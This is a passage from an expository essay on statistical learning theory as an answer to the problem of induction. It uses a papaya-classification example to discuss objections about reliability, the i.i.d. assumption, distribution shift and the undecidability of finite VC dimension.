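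This figure applies only before the learner sees the sample. If any of the seven papayas was green, the learner now knows which rule is true. If all seven were orange, the learner has no evidence about green ones. Seven orange papayas are equally likely under both rules, so each rule keeps the probability it had before. The learner therefore needs a prior to give the chosen rule a probability after sampling, though the guarantee before sampling didn't require one.

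In Abstracta, the philosopher Michael Strevens complains that this view leaves people without what they most want. An air traveler, for example, wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind the plane's design. On this view, one can say only that scientists arrived at the theory by a good method, and the theory itself is just a by-product of their work.

Harman and Kulkarni answer that the method does provide evidential support, because the data and the features of a new case together support a particular classification. That may be right, but the guarantee does not measure how strong the support is. When trained on seven orange papayas, the method classifies green ones as tasty, which the data do not support at all.

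Two other objections concern what reliability leaves out. Strevens suspects that a focus on reliability favors methods that are safe in every possible world over methods that learn quickly in nearly all of them. He imagines a science built on the nearest-neighbor rule, with an enormous and growing data bank but no laws or causal models. The philosopher Paul Thagard points out that people want to understand the world and learn things that matter. He could spend an afternoon gathering evidence that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, and his conclusion would be reliable but pointless. Understanding often requires riskier inferences, such as the inference that electrons or viruses exist.

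Harman and Kulkarni accept much of this. They never meant statistical learning theory to be a complete account of induction, and they say that proving a worst-case theorem does not commit anyone to preparing only for the worst case. The user can also choose the hypothesis class to serve other goals, for instance by including only rules that would help to explain the data.

### The uniformity in the sampling assumption

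The theorems also assume i.i.d. data, which builds in some of the uniformity that Hume said nobody could justify. If papayas are always drawn independently from the same distribution, the share of tasty ones in a large sample is probably close to the share among future papayas. Past frequencies are then a guide to future ones, which is much of what Hume questioned, but they don't settle how to predict the taste of a kind of fruit not yet tried.

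The statistician Glenn Shafer, writing in Abstracta, traces the dispute to letters between Jacob Bernoulli and Leibniz. In 1703, Bernoulli explained how past cases reveal probabilities. If a young person outlived an old one in 1,000 observed pairs and the reverse happened in 500, he reasoned, the young person is twice as likely to live longer. Leibniz replied that new diseases can arise, so no number of recorded deaths limits what may happen later.

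Shafer thinks the assumption seldom holds. He reports that datasets used to compare learning methods generally fail tests of whether their order is irrelevant, and that researchers therefore shuffle them first. Shuffling makes the training and test examples alike, but the cases that come up once the method is in use are not shuffled with them. Harman and Kulkarni reply that the assumption is good enough for some real tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and that the theory still works well if conditions change slowly.

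A weaker assumption is often enough. Shafer notes that prediction can succeed even if the mix of instances changes, as long as the relation between features and labels is stable. On the simplified island, suppose the share of green papayas rises from half to 90 percent, but papayas of each color are soft as often as before. The rule that only orange papayas are tasty then has a risk of 0.42, up from 0.30. The guarantee no longer applies, but the rule is still the best one based on color.

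However, whether the relation is stable depends on the features. Suppose the share of green papayas that are soft rises from 50 to 60 percent. The chance that a green papaya is tasty then rises from 45 to 52 percent, so the rule now gives green papayas the wrong label. The relation would have been stable if the features had included softness as well as color, because the chance of being tasty hasn't changed for any of the four combinations of color and softness.

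Learners can also change the distribution they learned from. Kevin Kelly criticizes statistical learning theory for treating prediction as passive, when people form beliefs in order to act and their actions alter the world. If shoppers learn that orange papayas are the good ones, the best of them may sell out early, and the remaining fruit no longer follows the original distribution.

Some guarantees hold without assuming any probability distribution if the learner predicts one case at a time and finds out each result before predicting the next. Regret bounds for pools of predictors are one example. Another comes from defensive forecasting, a method Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura developed for choosing probabilities that will pass statistical tests of their agreement with the outcomes, however the outcomes arise. But this requires continual feedback, which a juror deciding a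 single case doesn't get. The juror also has to choose which earlier cases to compare it with.

### A condition that no program can check

Harman and Kulkarni take finite VC dimension as the condition under which choosing the best-fitting rule from a class is reliable. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, objects that no general procedure can determine whether a class has finite VC dimension. If so, the problem of knowing when induction is reliable remains, because we still need to know when the condition holds.

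Zhao proves this for classes defined by formulas of arithmetic. The idea is to build a hypothesis class from a program that prints numbers. Let the instances be 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each time the program prints a new number, the class gains a hypothesis. The k-th hypothesis labels instance x with digit x of k in binary, counting digits from the right, starting at zero. If the program prints exactly 1,000 different numbers, the class has 1,000 hypotheses and a VC dimension of 9. If it prints new numbers forever, every finite pattern of labels eventually appears and the VC dimension is infinite. A procedure that recognized finite VC dimension could therefore tell whether any given program prints only finitely many different numbers, which no algorithm can do.

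No procedure can always settle on the right verdict about whether a program prints finitely or infinitely many numbers, even if it can change its verdict any number of times first. We could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code, printing a new number whenever the current verdict is "finite" and nothing while it is "infinite". If the verdict settles on "finite", the program prints forever, and if it settles on "infinite", the program stops printing, so the verdict is wrong either way. Zhao emphasizes this because philosophers in Kelly's tradition often count a question as answerable if some method eventually settles on the right answer.

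Learners can still use the guarantees despite this result, because they can choose classes whose VC dimension they know. Zhao acknowledges that we can usually tell whether a particular class meets the condition. The newcomer who uses softness cutoffs can prove in a few lines that the cutoffs have VC dimension 1, without a test that works for every class. If a computer stores each hypothesis in a fixed number of bits, the VC dimension is certainly finite, so its size is what matters. Zhao notes that for most classes nobody can calculate this size exactly, although researchers have developed ways to estimate it from data.
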